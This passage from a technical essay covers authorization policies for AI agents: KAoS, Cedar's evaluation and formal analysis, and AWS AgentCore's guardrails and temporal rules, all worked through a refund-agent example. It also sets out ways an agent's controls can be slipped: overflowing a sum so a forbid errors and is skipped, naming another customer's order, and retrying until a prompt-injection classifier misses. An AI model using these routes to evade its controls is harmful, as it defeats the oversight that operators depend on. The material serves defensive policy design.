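Here ∩ means the values that both sets contain, and \ means the values in the first set but not in the second. Piece k contains the actions in A that fall within B on every property before the kth and outside it on the kth. The pieces don't overlap each other, and together they cover everything in A that B leaves alone. For the refund policies they are:

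| Property | What replaces the permission |
|---|---|
| Agent | Customer-service agents other than trainees' agents may issue refunds on any order |
| Action | Nothing, because both policies concern refunds |
| Order | Trainees' agents may issue refunds on orders up to 90 days old |

The two new permissions inherit priority 1 and keep a link to the original permission, so KAoS can restore it if someone deletes the prohibition. KPAT shows the result to the administrator for approval, and each guard then receives only the pieces that concern its own agents.

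Bradshaw and colleagues worked through the opposite case in an exercise where the fictional country of Arabello forbade its headquarters' agents to communicate with anyone outside. A narrower permission with a higher priority let one intelligence agent send reports on enemy submarines to the coalition. KAoS replaced the general ban with three smaller ones, which covered all the other agents, the intelligence agent's messages to outsiders who were not in the coalition, and its messages to the coalition that failed a content filter.

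Harmonization automatically applies a condition such as the 90-day limit to every permission it should restrict, whereas XACML and Rego authors may have to copy it into each one by hand. But the number of policies can grow quickly, because one conflict can split a policy into as many pieces as the action has properties, and a second conflict may split those pieces again. The administrator then has to approve a list of automatically generated fragments.

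Bradshaw and colleagues had already begun to avoid harmonization in many cases, for speed. In the 2008 version, if a new policy conflicts with one of equal rank, KAoS rejects it and recommends ways to resolve the conflict. If the ranks differ, both policies stay as written and the guard applies the higher-ranking one when an action arrives. This keeps the policies readable, but a prohibition that lies wholly within a higher-ranking permission can now remain in the list without ever taking effect. Under either method, the check finds policies that contradict each other but cannot detect a policy written with 90 days where the company meant 30.

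### From a theorem prover to a lookup table

According to the 2004 article, KAoS classified an action with the Java Theorem Prover, a Stanford program that derives conclusions from logical statements. The prover returned the policies whose classes contained the action, and KAoS sorted them by precedence. KAoS also used the prover to find conflicts between policies. Using it for every action means that each request has to wait for a slow, general-purpose tool.

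By 2008 the prover, or a similar reasoner, did its work when an administrator committed a policy. The directory service then compiled the policy into something like a hash table, which lets a program find an entry directly instead of searching for it. Each policy's entry listed the attributes of the action, the acceptable values and the related attributes in the ontology. The guard only had to compare values with these entries.

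Compiling also maps the policy's terms to the program's. In an example from Uszok and colleagues, a policy covers publishing weather reports, but the program has only a general "publish" method that takes the content as a parameter. The compiled policy controls "publish" and restricts that parameter to weather reports. Some of what the compiler stores, such as the list of agents in a group, can go out of date, so the directory service sends an update when agents register or leave.

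The change was gradual. In 2003 Uszok and colleagues already preferred to answer questions locally, in the enforcer or close to it. In the 2004 demonstration, KAoS translated policies from OWL into a more efficient form and stored the results of the reasoning with them. The 2008 account adds only the format and a guard that can work without a full reasoner.

The published timings come from different versions of KAoS, and most lack a description of the hardware. The latest are in *Toward a Flexible Ontology-Based Policy Approach for Network Operations* (Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011).

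| Source | Operation | Time | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uszok and colleagues, 2003 | Committing a policy and resolving conflicts | A fraction of a second, plus typically ten times as long to enter the policy in the prover's database | 1.2 GHz Pentium III, 640 MB of memory, Java 1.3.1 |
| Uszok and colleagues, 2004 | Answering an enforcer | Under 1 millisecond on average | Not stated |
| Uszok and colleagues, 2004 | Checking and distributing a policy update | A few seconds | Over 1,000 agents, a dozen or more platforms, hundreds of policies |
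| Uszok and colleagues, 2008 | Checking an action in the guard | A few milliseconds | Not stated |
| Uszok and colleagues, 2011 | Committing a policy | About 120 milliseconds each for more than 50 at once, about 200 for fewer | Hardware not stated |
| Uszok and colleagues, 2011 | Deciding on an authorization | 40 milliseconds | Many active policies; hardware not stated |

The decision times reported for 2011 are at least forty times longer than those for 2004, despite the compiled format, but they don't show that decisions became slower, because the machines, the policies and perhaps the operation itself differed. More usefully, the 2011 study found that the time for an authorization stayed flat as policies accumulated, because the guard has to find only the one policy that decides. The time for obligations grew in proportion to their number, because the guard has to examine every obligation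 that matches.

### Duties an enforcer cannot impose by blocking

An obligation in KAoS is a policy of its own, whereas XACML attaches obligations to decisions. A KAoS obligation usually falls on an agent, and an event or a lapse of time can trigger it even when no request is pending. For example, a policy may require an agent to report its status to its supervisor every five minutes.

An enforcer works by blocking forbidden messages, so it can't correct an agent's failure to send a required one. Bradshaw and colleagues describe two mechanisms for this case, monitors and enablers. A monitor watches for the required report and, if none comes, can try to fix the fault, reduce the agent's permissions or publish the lapse to a reputation service. An enabler performs the duty itself by querying the agent's status and sending the report to the supervisor. An enabler is the better choice for the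 email about refunds above $200, because sending it then doesn't depend on a model.

In 2003 KAoS could represent obligations and check them for conflicts but could not yet enforce them. The 2004 demonstration put two handlers in front of a web service. One checked whether a request was allowed, and the other then carried out any obligations the request triggered, such as a call to a logging service. By 2008 the guard returned an agent's obligations in order of importance, and add-on components could monitor them or pass them to another agent.

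The early conflict check has a clear advantage for obligations. If one policy requires the agent to email the supervisor and another forbids it to send email, KAoS can report the contradiction when the administrator commits the second policy. With an XACML gateway, the contradiction would not show up until the first refund arrived and the email failed.

### What the developers built with it

KAoS had its largest recorded test in UltraLog, a DARPA military logistics programme, which is the source of the 2004 figure for policy updates among more than a thousand agents. Uszok and colleagues call the evaluations rigorous and the performance acceptable. In a later field exercise for the US Navy's research office, two people and five robots searched for an intruder on a pier and coordinated through KAoS over a wireless network. Other KAoS work included prototypes for military radios and a system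 that helped determine which sensitive documents a soldier could receive and when a human could approve a release.

In one of the 2004 projects, a planning program searched a directory of web services for helicopters and hospitals to rescue a downed pilot in a fictional scenario. A coalition policy barred the use of transport from a country named Gao, so an enforcer intercepted the search results and removed Gao's helicopters, just as a tool gateway can remove forbidden tools from an agent's list. KAoS also checked the plan before anyone carried it out, found an obligation to notify the coalition's commander, and added that step. Some checks have to wait until the plan runs, because KAoS cannot always tell in advance whether a partly specified step will be permitted.

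One project used KAoS for grid computing, in which organizations share computers. When the guard approved a request, the client received a temporary certificate to show to the service. KAoS could not revoke the certificate, so a new policy did not affect that client until the certificate expired, a delay that cached decisions also cause.

The developers acknowledged other difficulties. New users found ontologies daunting, so KPAT used English sentences. In 2003 the system could not adequately reason about an action composed of smaller actions, a weakness that would matter for an agent whose steps are harmless individually but may be harmful together. In *Policy-Based Governance of Complex Distributed Systems*, a 2013 draft, Bradshaw, Uszok and Montanari add that programmers usually have to close the gap between a high-level policy and the code that enforces it. They also write that there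 was "still no real large-scale deployment of policy management". This must refer to managing networks and systems, since they count XACML among the most widely used access control languages.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the people who built KAoS, and most of the applications were demonstrations or prototypes. The evidence shows that the design could run on many platforms, but it includes no count of how often an enforcer missed a forbidden action or blocked a legitimate one, and no trial in which anyone attacked the guards.

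### Typed actions and free text

A KAoS guard never had to interpret what an agent wrote, because people had settled what each action and its properties meant before the agent ran. The developer of each enforcer had to understand how the ontology defined the action, and wrote code that filled in each property under its correct name. A property's value could be the identifier of something already registered with the directory service, such as a robot.

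A language model writes the arguments of a tool call, and some of them would fit easily into KAoS. The refund tool accepts an amount and an order number, which an enforcer could turn into a refund action with two properties, much as the COAZ formulas turn them into an AuthZEN request. But a value can have the correct type and still be false, so an order date that the model supplied would be no safer in KAoS than in AWS's sample policy.

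Free text is harder to check. Suppose the company forbids its agents to email customer records to outsiders. The recipient's address is easy to check, but the model writes the body of the message and may paraphrase a record without copying any field. KAoS had a component for this kind of content, the semantic matcher, which determined whether a value belonged to a given class. The Arabello content filter needed this kind of classification to separate reports on enemy submarines from reports on other ships. For ordinary prose, the matcher would probably have to be a statistical classifier or another language model, and the policy would be only as reliable as the matcher's output. If the matcher could not classify a message and the enforcer left that property blank, KAoS would apply the 2003 rule for missing values, treat the message as containing customer records and block it. This would also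 block a lot of harmless mail.

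## How Cedar decides and how its policies are checked

KAoS compared a new policy with the existing ones before any guard received it. Cedar, the language used for AgentCore's policies, allows stronger checks at the same stage. A program can prove that a set of policies never allows a certain kind of request, or produce an example of one that they do allow. Cedar's designers left out several features of ordinary programming languages to make these checks possible.

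AWS developed Cedar and released it as open source in 2023. By May 2026 it had joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), according to AWS, so the same body now hosts Cedar and Open Policy Agent. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language intended to be expressive, fast, safe and open to analysis. The CNCF project page, also titled *Cedar*, describes it in nearly the same terms. Expressiveness conflicts with the other three goals, because a construct that allows more kinds of rules may also be slow or impossible to reason about.

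### The refund policy in Cedar

A Cedar request has four parts: the principal (who is acting), the action, the resource and the context, a record of other facts about the request. The principal, action and resource are entities, each with a type and an identifier, such as `User::"john"` or `Order::"1042"`. An entity can have attributes, such as an order's date, and can belong to groups, which may belong to larger groups. The application supplies this entity data with the request because Cedar doesn't look it up, so the gateway has to query the order database itself.

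```
permit (
  principal == User::"john",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
when { context.amount < 500 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
when { resource.orderDate.offset(duration("90d")) < context.now };
```

Each policy begins with its effect, permit or forbid. The scope, in parentheses, limits the principal, action and resource, and the conditions follow `when` or `unless`. Here the date is an attribute of the order, so the model can't supply a false one in its tool call. The gateway must also supply the current time, because a Cedar policy can't read a clock.

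The authorizer, Cedar's decision point, evaluates each policy to true, false or an error. It then applies three rules in order, which Cedar's documentation sets out:

1. If any forbid is true, the decision is Deny.
2. Otherwise, if any permit is true, the decision is Allow.
3. Otherwise, the decision is Deny.

For the $300 refund on a three-week-old order, the permit is true and the forbid is false, so the decision is Allow. For the $700 refund, both are false, so the third rule gives Deny. If the $300 refund is for a four-month-old order, both are true, and the decision is Deny because the forbid overrides the permit.

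The reply also lists the policies that determined the decision. The list contains the forbid policy for the four-month-old order and is empty for the $700 refund. Although Cedar has only two decisions, an administrator can therefore tell whether a policy prohibited the request or no policy permitted it, much as XACML distinguishes Deny from NotApplicable.

The order of the policies doesn't matter, because evaluating one cannot change the data that another reads. Cedar doesn't let authors choose a combining algorithm, so nobody can override a forbid by writing a stronger permit. An author who wants to exempt supervisors from the 90-day rule has to add an `unless` clause to the forbid. AWS points out that this clause doesn't grant access, so the supervisors still need a permit.

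A company with thousands of policies doesn't have to evaluate them all for each request. Cutler and colleagues describe a technique called slicing, which indexes each policy by the principal and resource in its scope. For John's request, the authorizer collects only the policies whose scope names John, one of his groups or no principal, and also names the order, a group containing it or no resource. The other policies cannot match. Slicing does not help with a policy that identifies John only in a `when` clause, because the index covers only the scope.

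### When a forbid raises an error

Suppose the order's record has no date. The permit policy doesn't use the date, so it evaluates to true. The forbid policy reads the date, and reading a missing attribute is an error in Cedar, so the authorizer skips that policy. Only the permit is left, and the gateway pays the refund. The natural Rego version has the same outcome, while the XACML version normally returns Indeterminate and KAoS would normally block the refund.

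Unlike the Rego version, Cedar reports the failure. Its reply lists every policy that raised an error, whatever the decision.

Cedar skips any policy that causes an error when evaluated. Its designers considered denying the request instead. According to the documentation, they decided against it because an application that worked well with 100 policies could start refusing everything after someone added a faulty 101st. Skipping is still the only mode in the source code of Cedar 4.11.0, though developers debated others, according to a comment there.

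Their argument is weaker for forbids than for permits, because skipping a faulty forbid can grant access, while skipping a faulty permit can only remove it. XACML's extended Indeterminate values take account of this difference. An application that uses Cedar can also do this by looking up the failed policies and refusing the request if any of them is a forbid. The blog One Cloud Please suggests the simpler rule of overriding an Allow if the reply contains any error. Either rule has to be in the application's code. If the gateway queries Cedar through AuthZEN, the override is safest in the decision point, because a reply of true may omit the error.

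### What a schema catches

Authors can find many such errors before deployment by giving Cedar a schema, which lists the types of entity, their attributes and the form of each request. One for the refund policy could be:

```
entity User;
entity Order { orderDate?: datetime };

action refund appliesTo {
  principal: User,
  resource: Order,
  context: { amount: Long, now: datetime }
};
```

The question mark makes the order date optional. Cedar's validator checks each policy against the schema and reports misspelled names, comparisons between text and numbers, and optional attributes that a policy reads without first testing that they exist. It would reject the forbid policy above for reading an optional attribute without that test.

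To satisfy the validator, the author has to test for the date with `has`. The obvious way is to put the test in front of the old condition:

```
when {
  resource has orderDate &&
  resource.orderDate.offset(duration("90d")) < context.now
}
```

The policy now passes validation, but the gateway still pays the undated refund. Without a date the condition is false, so the forbid doesn't apply. The edit has even removed the error message that might have alerted someone. The author should instead forbid every refund unless the order is provably recent:

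```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
unless {
  resource has orderDate &&
  context.now <= resource.orderDate.offset(duration("90d"))
};
```

This is the same remedy as in Rego, and One Cloud Please uses the same form in an example about network access.

The author could also declare the date mandatory in the schema, and the original forbid would then pass validation. But the authorizer doesn't compare requests with the schema unless the application asks it to. Cedar's page on validation warns that a valid policy can then fail on data that breaks the schema. Cedar's tools for checking data don't confirm that entities exist, so even an application that uses them can miss an order whose whole record is absent, as is likely when the order database is down.

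| 90-day forbid | Validator | Order has no date | Gateway supplies no order record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads an optional date directly | Rejects it | Allow with an error, if someone deploys it anyway | Allow with an error, if someone deploys it anyway |
| Reads a mandatory date directly | Accepts it | Allow with an error, unless the gateway checks its data against the schema | Allow with an error |
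| Tests for an optional date after `when` | Accepts it | Allow | Allow |
| Tests for an optional date after `unless` | Accepts it | Deny | Deny |

Validation also doesn't prevent arithmetic overflow. Cedar stores integers in 64 bits and raises an error if a sum is too large. Suppose a permit lets John refund any amount, and a forbid blocks refunds when the amount plus earlier refunds on the order exceeds $500. If the model produces an amount of 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 and the customer has already received $150, the sum overflows, the authorizer skips the forbid because of the error, and the decision is Allow. The refund tool would presumably reject such an amount, but putting the upper limit in the permit, as in John's policy, avoids the problem.

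### Turning policies into formulas

A Cedar policy can test whether a value belongs to a set or an entity belongs to a group, and it can do simple text matching and arithmetic. It cannot write to a file, send a message or change a variable. It also cannot contain general loops, so every evaluation ends. Cutler and colleagues say that running time is usually proportional to the length of the policies, but can be quadratic at worst for some set operations.

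These limits also make policies easy to translate into logic. Without loops or side effects, each policy becomes a formula of fixed size whose only unknowns are the request and the entity data. A loop would force the formula to cover an unknown number of repetitions, and a side effect would make the result depend on what ran earlier.

For the refund policies, let *a* be the amount, *d* the order date and *t* the current time. Leaving out errors, the translation is:

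```
Permit  =  (the user is John) and (a < 500)
Forbid  =  d + 90 days < t
Allow   =  Permit and not Forbid
```

To find out whether the policies could ever allow a refund of $500 or more, a tool adds `a >= 500` to the formula for Allow and gives the result to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. Here there are none, because *a* cannot be both below 500 and at least 500. This proves that the policies never allow such a refund, whatever the order or date, which testing individual cases could not prove.

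With `a < 0` instead, the solver finds a solution, such as a refund of minus $300 on a recent order, because the policy has no lower limit. Depending on the refund tool, a negative refund might charge the customer.

The real translation represents integers as 64-bit numbers and includes the errors that validation cannot rule out, so a solver could find the overflow in the running total, which the validator misses.

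Groups were harder to translate. Suppose a condition requires team A to belong to team B and team B to belong to team A. Cedar doesn't allow circular membership, so no real data can satisfy this condition, but a solver without that rule would report a false example. Stating the rule for all possible teams can keep the solver from finishing. The compiler that Cutler and colleagues wrote states the rule only for the entities that the policies can reach, which excludes false examples and still guarantees an answer in principle.

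Cedar's designers claim that no earlier authorization language had a translation that was sound, complete and decidable. If a translation is sound, a proof never overlooks a violation. If it is complete, every reported violation is real, and if it is decidable, the solver can always settle the question. By their account, one analysis tool for XACML covered a limited subset of the language, and another translation was neither sound nor complete. They expect an analyzer for Rego to be difficult to build because no general procedure can tell whether two Datalog programs are equivalent.

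### Two mistakes that a solver can find

AWS's post on choosing Cedar, from May 2026, gives two examples that are easy to misread. In the first, a permit lets customers in the Gold tier process refunds below $100. A forbid blocks refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. As formulas:

```
Permit  =  (tier is Gold) and (a < 100)
Forbid  =  (tier is Gold or Platinum) and (a < 500)
```

Any request that satisfies the permit comes from a Gold customer and is below $100. It is therefore also below $500 and satisfies the forbid, so the permit never has any effect.

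A forbid can overlap a permit on purpose, as the 90-day rule does to remove old orders from John's permit. But a permit that a forbid covers completely is a warning sign. The solver can't determine which policy is wrong. The author may have meant to forbid refunds above $500 and reversed the comparison, or may have wanted to suspend refunds and forgotten to delete the permit.

AWS's other example is an edit. A policy permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited-edition products. Someone changes the exception so that it applies only if the order includes limited-edition products *and* has more than 200 items. An extra condition looks stricter. But it narrows the exception and so widens the permission. With *q* for the quantity and *L* for an order that includes limited editions:

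```
Old allow          =  (q >= 50) and not L
New allow          =  (q >= 50) and not (L and q > 200)

New but not old    =  L and (50 <= q <= 200)
Old but not new    =  impossible
```

The new policy allows everything the old one did, plus limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items, such as AWS's example of an order of 73. A tester who tried 250 limited-edition items would be refused under both versions and might conclude that the exception still worked. Cedar's analysis tool compares the versions for each action and labels this action "More permissive" and the unchanged refund action "Equivalent".

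Whether two policies are equivalent can also depend on the schema. Cutler and colleagues replaced one policy covering a list of actions with a separate policy for each action. The two versions behave identically until someone adds a new action to the schema under one of the listed actions. The original policy then covers the new action, but the separate policies do not. On their three sample applications, the tool took an average of 75.1 milliseconds to build and solve such a comparison, quick enough to run at every edit.

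### What the proofs cover

Cutler and colleagues also modeled Cedar in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They proved that a forbid that evaluates to true always leads to Deny, that every Allow has a permit behind it, and that slicing never drops a policy that could match. The proofs establish that Cedar follows its rules, which include skipping a forbid that raises an error. They don't help with the undated refund, because its forbid raises an error and so never evaluates to true.

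Applications run a separate version of Cedar written in Rust, which has no such proof. The developers run the Rust code and the Lean model on large numbers of random policies and requests and look for differences. By 2024 this testing had found nearly two dozen bugs.

In 2024 the proof for the translation into formulas existed only on paper. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) moved it into Lean and proved five analyses sound and complete. Two of them determine whether a set of policies denies every request and whether it allows every request. The other three compare two sets, determining whether they are equivalent, whether they have no allowed request in common, and whether one allows every request the other allows. The framework took 158 hours to model and 505 hours to prove correct. Adding the five analyses then took one working day.

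A demonstration tool built on these models found possible mistakes, such as a redundant policy, in three of the eight sample applications that Cedar's developers had published. Typical queries took under 20 milliseconds to build and under 40 to solve. AWS uses a Rust version in production and compares it daily with the Lean one. The proof does not cover the solver.

Torlak's analyses also assume that the data contains every entity that the policies or the request refer to. Without this assumption, she explains, missing entities could break nearly every interesting property. A company could therefore have a valid proof that John never refunds an order more than 90 days old, and the gateway could still pay such a refund if it fails to load the order's record.

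### Speed against Rego and OpenFGA

The Cedar paper includes a benchmark against Rego and OpenFGA, an open-source system that decides access from stored relationships, such as who owns which folder. Cutler and colleagues, most of them at AWS, wrote policies for three applications in each language. Two were OpenFGA examples modelled on Google Drive and GitHub, and the third was a to-do list that the Cedar team designed.

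They ran Cedar 3.0.1, Rego 0.61.0 and a development version of OpenFGA on one type of Amazon server. For each size of application they generated 200 random sets of data and 500 requests for each set, and confirmed that all three systems gave the same answers. They timed only the decision, with policies and data already in memory. Averaged over the sizes, Cedar's median time was 29 to 35 times shorter than OpenFGA's and 43 to 81 times shorter than Rego's. For the Google Drive example, the times in microseconds were:

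| System | Median, 5 users, groups, documents and folders | Median, 50 of each | Slowest 1% of requests, 50 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 4 | 5 | Under 10 |
| OpenFGA | 89 | 219 | At least 3,012 |
| Rego | 76 | 676 | At least 1,933 |

The three examples suit Cedar because they depend on nested groups. Cedar and OpenFGA have built-in operations for these, whereas the Rego policies had to search the group structure on every request. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that computing the memberships beforehand makes Rego scale much better but moves part of the logic into the application. OpenFGA's developers had also told them that its in-memory store is mainly for debugging and not optimized.

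The refund policy has no groups, so the gap would probably be smaller there. Even the slower systems decided within a few milliseconds, so the gap would hardly matter to an agent.

### A schema from tool descriptions

Cedar's validator needs a schema, and few companies would write one for every tool. AgentCore generates it from the descriptions that the tools already publish through MCP, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*, and every policy has to conform to it. In a sample refund tool from AWS, the order number is text, the amount is an integer, and a reason is optional. Without its namespaces, the relevant part of a schema for this tool could look like this:

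```
action "RefundTool__process_refund" appliesTo {
  principal: OAuthUser,
  resource: Gateway,
  context: {
    input: { orderId: String, amount: Long, reason?: String }
  }
};
```

The principal's identifier comes from the user's access token, and other claims in the token, such as the username, become tags that a policy can read. The resource is the gateway, so a policy cannot read the order's attributes from it as the earlier examples did. AWS's 90-day forbid policy reads `context.input.orderDate`, but it would fail validation against this sample tool, which takes no order date. Even if the tool took one, the policy would work only if the schema gave that argument Cedar's date type, and JSON, the format of tool calls, has no date type.

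A schema generated this way can change whenever the tool descriptions change. Suppose the refund tool's developer renames `amount` to `refundAmount`. Existing policies would then read an attribute that no longer exists, so the authorizer would skip them. Someone would soon notice that a permit with the $500 limit had stopped working, but nobody would notice that a forbid on refunds above $500 was being skipped until a large refund went out. Cedar's documentation recommends reviewing the affected policies after any schema change.

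### Policies that a language model drafts

AgentCore also lets an administrator describe a rule in English. A language model drafts the Cedar policy, and the validator checks that the tools and arguments in it exist. The solver then looks for drafts that allow everything, deny everything or contain a condition that cannot be true. AWS's example of an impossible condition is a permit that requires a customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum, where the author meant "or". The findings guide corrections to the draft. AWS writes that this loop significantly improves accuracy, but the post gives no measurement.

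Researchers have built similar systems. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) also generates a schema from MCP tool definitions, but it gives the model the agent's instructions and the company's policy documents as well. One component drafts policies and others criticize them until the set reaches a quality threshold. *AutoCedar* (2026) also uses a verifier to guide the drafting.

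When an administrator attaches policies to a gateway, AgentCore analyses the whole set and rejects the operation if it finds a likely error. Some findings will be harmless. For example, a permit that allows everything is correct for a lookup tool that a company wants every user to have. When someone creates a policy through a configuration template, AWS lets them either fail on any finding or ignore all findings, but not accept one finding and still fail on others. An author who wants the lookup permit may therefore switch off the check that would have caught a real mistake in the same policy.

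AgentCore's policy language is now Dogwood, which accepts every valid Cedar policy and adds AWS's conditions for guardrails and past events.

### Consistent policies that miss their purpose

AWS's sample policy wrongly refuses a refund of exactly $500, but it would have passed every check above if a model had drafted it. The tool and the argument exist, some requests satisfy the condition and others don't, and no other policy conflicts with this one. The checks would also miss the negative refund.

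Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, which describes a policy proxy for agents. They write that, given an accurate schema, Cedar's analysis can find conflicts, rules that have no effect and complete denials, but cannot check whether the rules match what the organization intended. A person is still responsible for setting the right limit.

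A solver can compare a policy with its purpose only if someone writes the purpose as a second policy. If a member of the finance team independently wrote `amount <= 500`, an equivalence check would show that the two policies differ on a refund of exactly $500. A second draft by the same model from the same sentence is less useful because it may repeat the misreading.

Most people who own a refund rule, such as a finance manager, won't write Cedar, but they can judge whether a policy's outcomes are right without reading it. The solver can give them examples to judge, such as a $500 refund that the policy refuses, a refund of minus $300 that it allows, or 73 limited-edition items that would become discounted if the policy were edited.

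## Where the facts and the history behind a decision come from

A solver can prove that a property holds for every request a policy might receive, but a running gateway decides each call using the facts it has at that moment. For John's $300 refund, those facts include his role, the order date and any refunds the agent has already made. Some of the facts come from systems the agent cannot influence, and others come from the model.

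### Fetching a fact, loading it or sending it

When an XACML request lacks the order date, the context handler can query an information point connected to the order database. The IETF framework by Yavatkar and colleagues also let the decision point query directories, authentication servers, and accounting and billing databases, but it had no general term for these sources.

OPA usually works with facts it already has. An operator can load them into the `data` document in advance, for instance as a bundle of files that OPA downloads at intervals, or the gateway can send them in `input`. Rego's `http.send` function can also query a web server during evaluation. Cedar has no such function, so the application must supply every fact.

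Loading works well for a list of supervisors, which is short and rarely changes, but a copy of the order database would be large and always slightly out of date. Sending facts with the request keeps them fresh, but the gateway must be set up in advance to send the facts the policies need. Suppose the company starts with only the $500 limit and later adds the 90-day rule. With XACML, an administrator writes the rule and the handler fetches the date, provided an information point for orders exists. With Cedar, a developer may first have to change the gateway to fetch and send the date, which removes some of the benefit of keeping rules outside the program.

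In return, a Cedar decision is easy to reproduce. An auditor who has the policies, the request and its entity data can rerun the decision months later. If a decision point fetched the order date during evaluation, the auditor also needs a record of that value, because the database may have changed since.

### Who vouches for each part of a refund

The decision point handles all facts alike, so the policy author has to know where each one came from.

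| Fact | Source | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| John's identity and role | The login service, which signs the access token | His role may have changed since the service issued the token |
| Order date and price | The company's order database | The model chose which order to look up |
| Order number, amount and reason | The model | Any of them may be wrong |

Some rules need only the facts in the user's token. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Sales and Finance employees share one agent. The login service puts each employee's department into the token, and the database returns only that department's records. If an injected instruction tells the agent to fetch invoices for a Sales employee, the database returns nothing, because the model can't edit the token. The protection is weaker for stored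 documents, which the application filters by department. AWS recommends separate document stores for companies that need stricter isolation.

No token contains the correct refund amount. AWS writes that policies constrain the model's inputs to allowed values, and John's $500 limit blocks a $700 refund. But if the company owes a customer $30 and the model writes $300, the policy permits the refund because it is within the limit. The limit caps the loss from a wrong amount but doesn't show whether the amount is wrong.

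Comparing the amount with the company's records narrows the gap. A policy could require the refund to be no more than the order's price, or no more than the price of the items the warehouse has received back. If the records fully determine the amount, the tool can calculate the refund from the order number instead of accepting an amount. Some refunds, such as a partial refund for a scratched table, need judgment because no database holds the right figure. The company has to have a person approve these or accept the risk up to the limit.

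The order number needs checking too. If a deceived agent can't refund a four-month-old order, it may name another customer's order from last week, and the gateway will fetch an accurate date for the wrong order. To prevent this, the policy must compare the order's owner with the customer's identity, which has to come from a source other than the model, such as the customer's login.

### Interceptors as information points

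An operator can attach an interceptor, a function the operator writes, to AgentCore Gateway to add facts to a request before the policy engine evaluates it. For a refund, the interceptor could read the order number from the call, query the order database and add the order's age in days. It serves the same purpose as an XACML information point, but runs before evaluation, whether or not a policy needs the fact.

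AgentCore generates its policy schema from the tool descriptions, so the refund tool would probably have to declare the order's age as an argument before a policy could read it. The model could then fill in a false age, so the interceptor must replace any existing value with the age from the database. If the database doesn't respond, the interceptor should refuse the call, or at least remove the model's value and rely on a policy that forbids refunds without a known age.

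The solver's proof also doesn't cover the interceptor. Cedar's analysis can prove that no request with an age above 90 gets through, but if the interceptor calculates that age from the delivery date instead of the order date, the gateway will still allow refunds that the company meant to forbid.

### Classifier scores inside a policy

Policies in AgentCore can also use scores from Bedrock Guardrails, an AWS service that screens text with classifiers. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for categories such as violent content, prompt injection and personal data. A policy names the text to screen and compares the score with a threshold. With shortened names, a check on the reason that the model gives for a refund could look like this:

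```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
when guardrails {
  BedrockGuardrails::PromptAttack(
    ["PROMPT_INJECTION"], [context.input.reason]
  )["PROMPT_INJECTION"]
    .confidenceScore.greaterThan(decimal("0.4"))
};
```

The gateway sends the text to the classifier and adds the score to the facts for the decision. Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, tested a similar rule that forbids prompts with a violence score above 0.2. With a language model behind the gateway, the rule blocked a threat in English every time, but blocked a threat in Japanese in only three of four identical attempts. Jinno writes that this was probably because the score varied around the threshold.

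This weakens AWS's claim that Cedar policies "always produce the same authorization decision for identical requests". The claim remains true if the score counts as part of the request, since 0.25 always exceeds 0.2. But whoever sends the text does not control the score and may get a different decision by sending the same text again.

The difference matters because agents readily retry failed calls. If the classifier catches a text three times in four and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four attempts gets through is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68 percent. Four trials are far too few to establish the real rate, but at any rate below 100 percent, retrying raises the chance that the text gets through. The $500 limit blocks a $700 request no matter how many times the agent retries it. A classifier can add a useful check on free text, which exact rules can't interpret, but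 it shouldn't replace a limit on an amount.

Setting the threshold also means balancing the risk of blocking harmless calls against the risk of missing harmful ones. Jinno recommends first running the policy in log-only mode and examining the scores. Policies that rely on a classifier can fail in ways the rule's text doesn't reveal. When Jinno wrote one rule for two model providers, the gateway refused even harmless prompts to one of them and returned an error that it could not evaluate the guardrail policy. Cedar alone would have skipped a forbid policy that produced an error, so AgentCore was stricter here. Writing a separate rule for each provider solved the problem.

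### Prepaid tokens and a decision point with memory

A limit on repeated refunds depends on earlier refunds. Yavatkar and colleagues specified a stateful decision point, which keeps information between requests, and gave an example that requires one.

In one example, a user buys a prepaid token for network service, like a telephone card, and puts its number in a reservation request. The decision point looks up the remaining credit and accepts the reservation if there is enough. When the credit runs out, something must detect this and end the service.

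Several network providers may read and reduce the same balance. If a token has ten units left and two reservations for eight units each arrive at different decision points at once, both points may read the balance before either reduces it, and both will then accept. Yavatkar and colleagues note that the database might need concurrency control (rules for simultaneous access), but leave the details outside the scope of their framework.

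They also consider when to charge. Ideally, the provider would charge only after the reservation succeeds, so that users don't pay for failed reservations. But a later charge leaves more time for other requests to spend the same credit. Hotels solve this by placing a hold on a guest's card, which immediately reduces the available credit. The hotel later turns the hold into a charge or releases it.

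Standard Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests. An application can supply a running total of refunds in the request's context, but its developers have to write the code that records each refund and adds up the amounts. *A Class of Concrete Reputation-Systems* (Krukow, Nielsen and Sassone, 2005) had already proposed putting history into the policy language. It defined policies as exact requirements on an agent's past behaviour, written in a logic for statements about earlier events.

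### Dogwood's event log and operators

AWS released Dogwood as open source in August 2026. Its temporal conditions let a rule depend on earlier tool calls and their results. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* lists three kinds of event that AgentCore records for this purpose.

| Event | When AgentCore records it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Request | For each authorized request | The tool's inputs |
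| Response | When the tool returns successfully | The inputs and outputs |
| Error | When a policy denies the request or the tool returns an error | The inputs |

Each event also identifies the principal, the resource, the request and the session (a series of related calls). A temporal condition searches this log with one of four operators, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*.

| Operator | Meaning | Use for refunds |
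|---|---|---|
| `formerly within` | A matching event occurred within the time window | A supervisor approved this refund in the last hour |
| `since within` | A condition has held since an earlier event | No refund has completed since the last approval |
| `count` | The number of matching events | At most three refunds in five minutes |
| `sum` | The total of a field over matching events | At most $1,000 of refunds in a day |

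Under the last rule, an agent could issue three $300 refunds. The gateway would deny a fourth because it would bring the total to $1,200.

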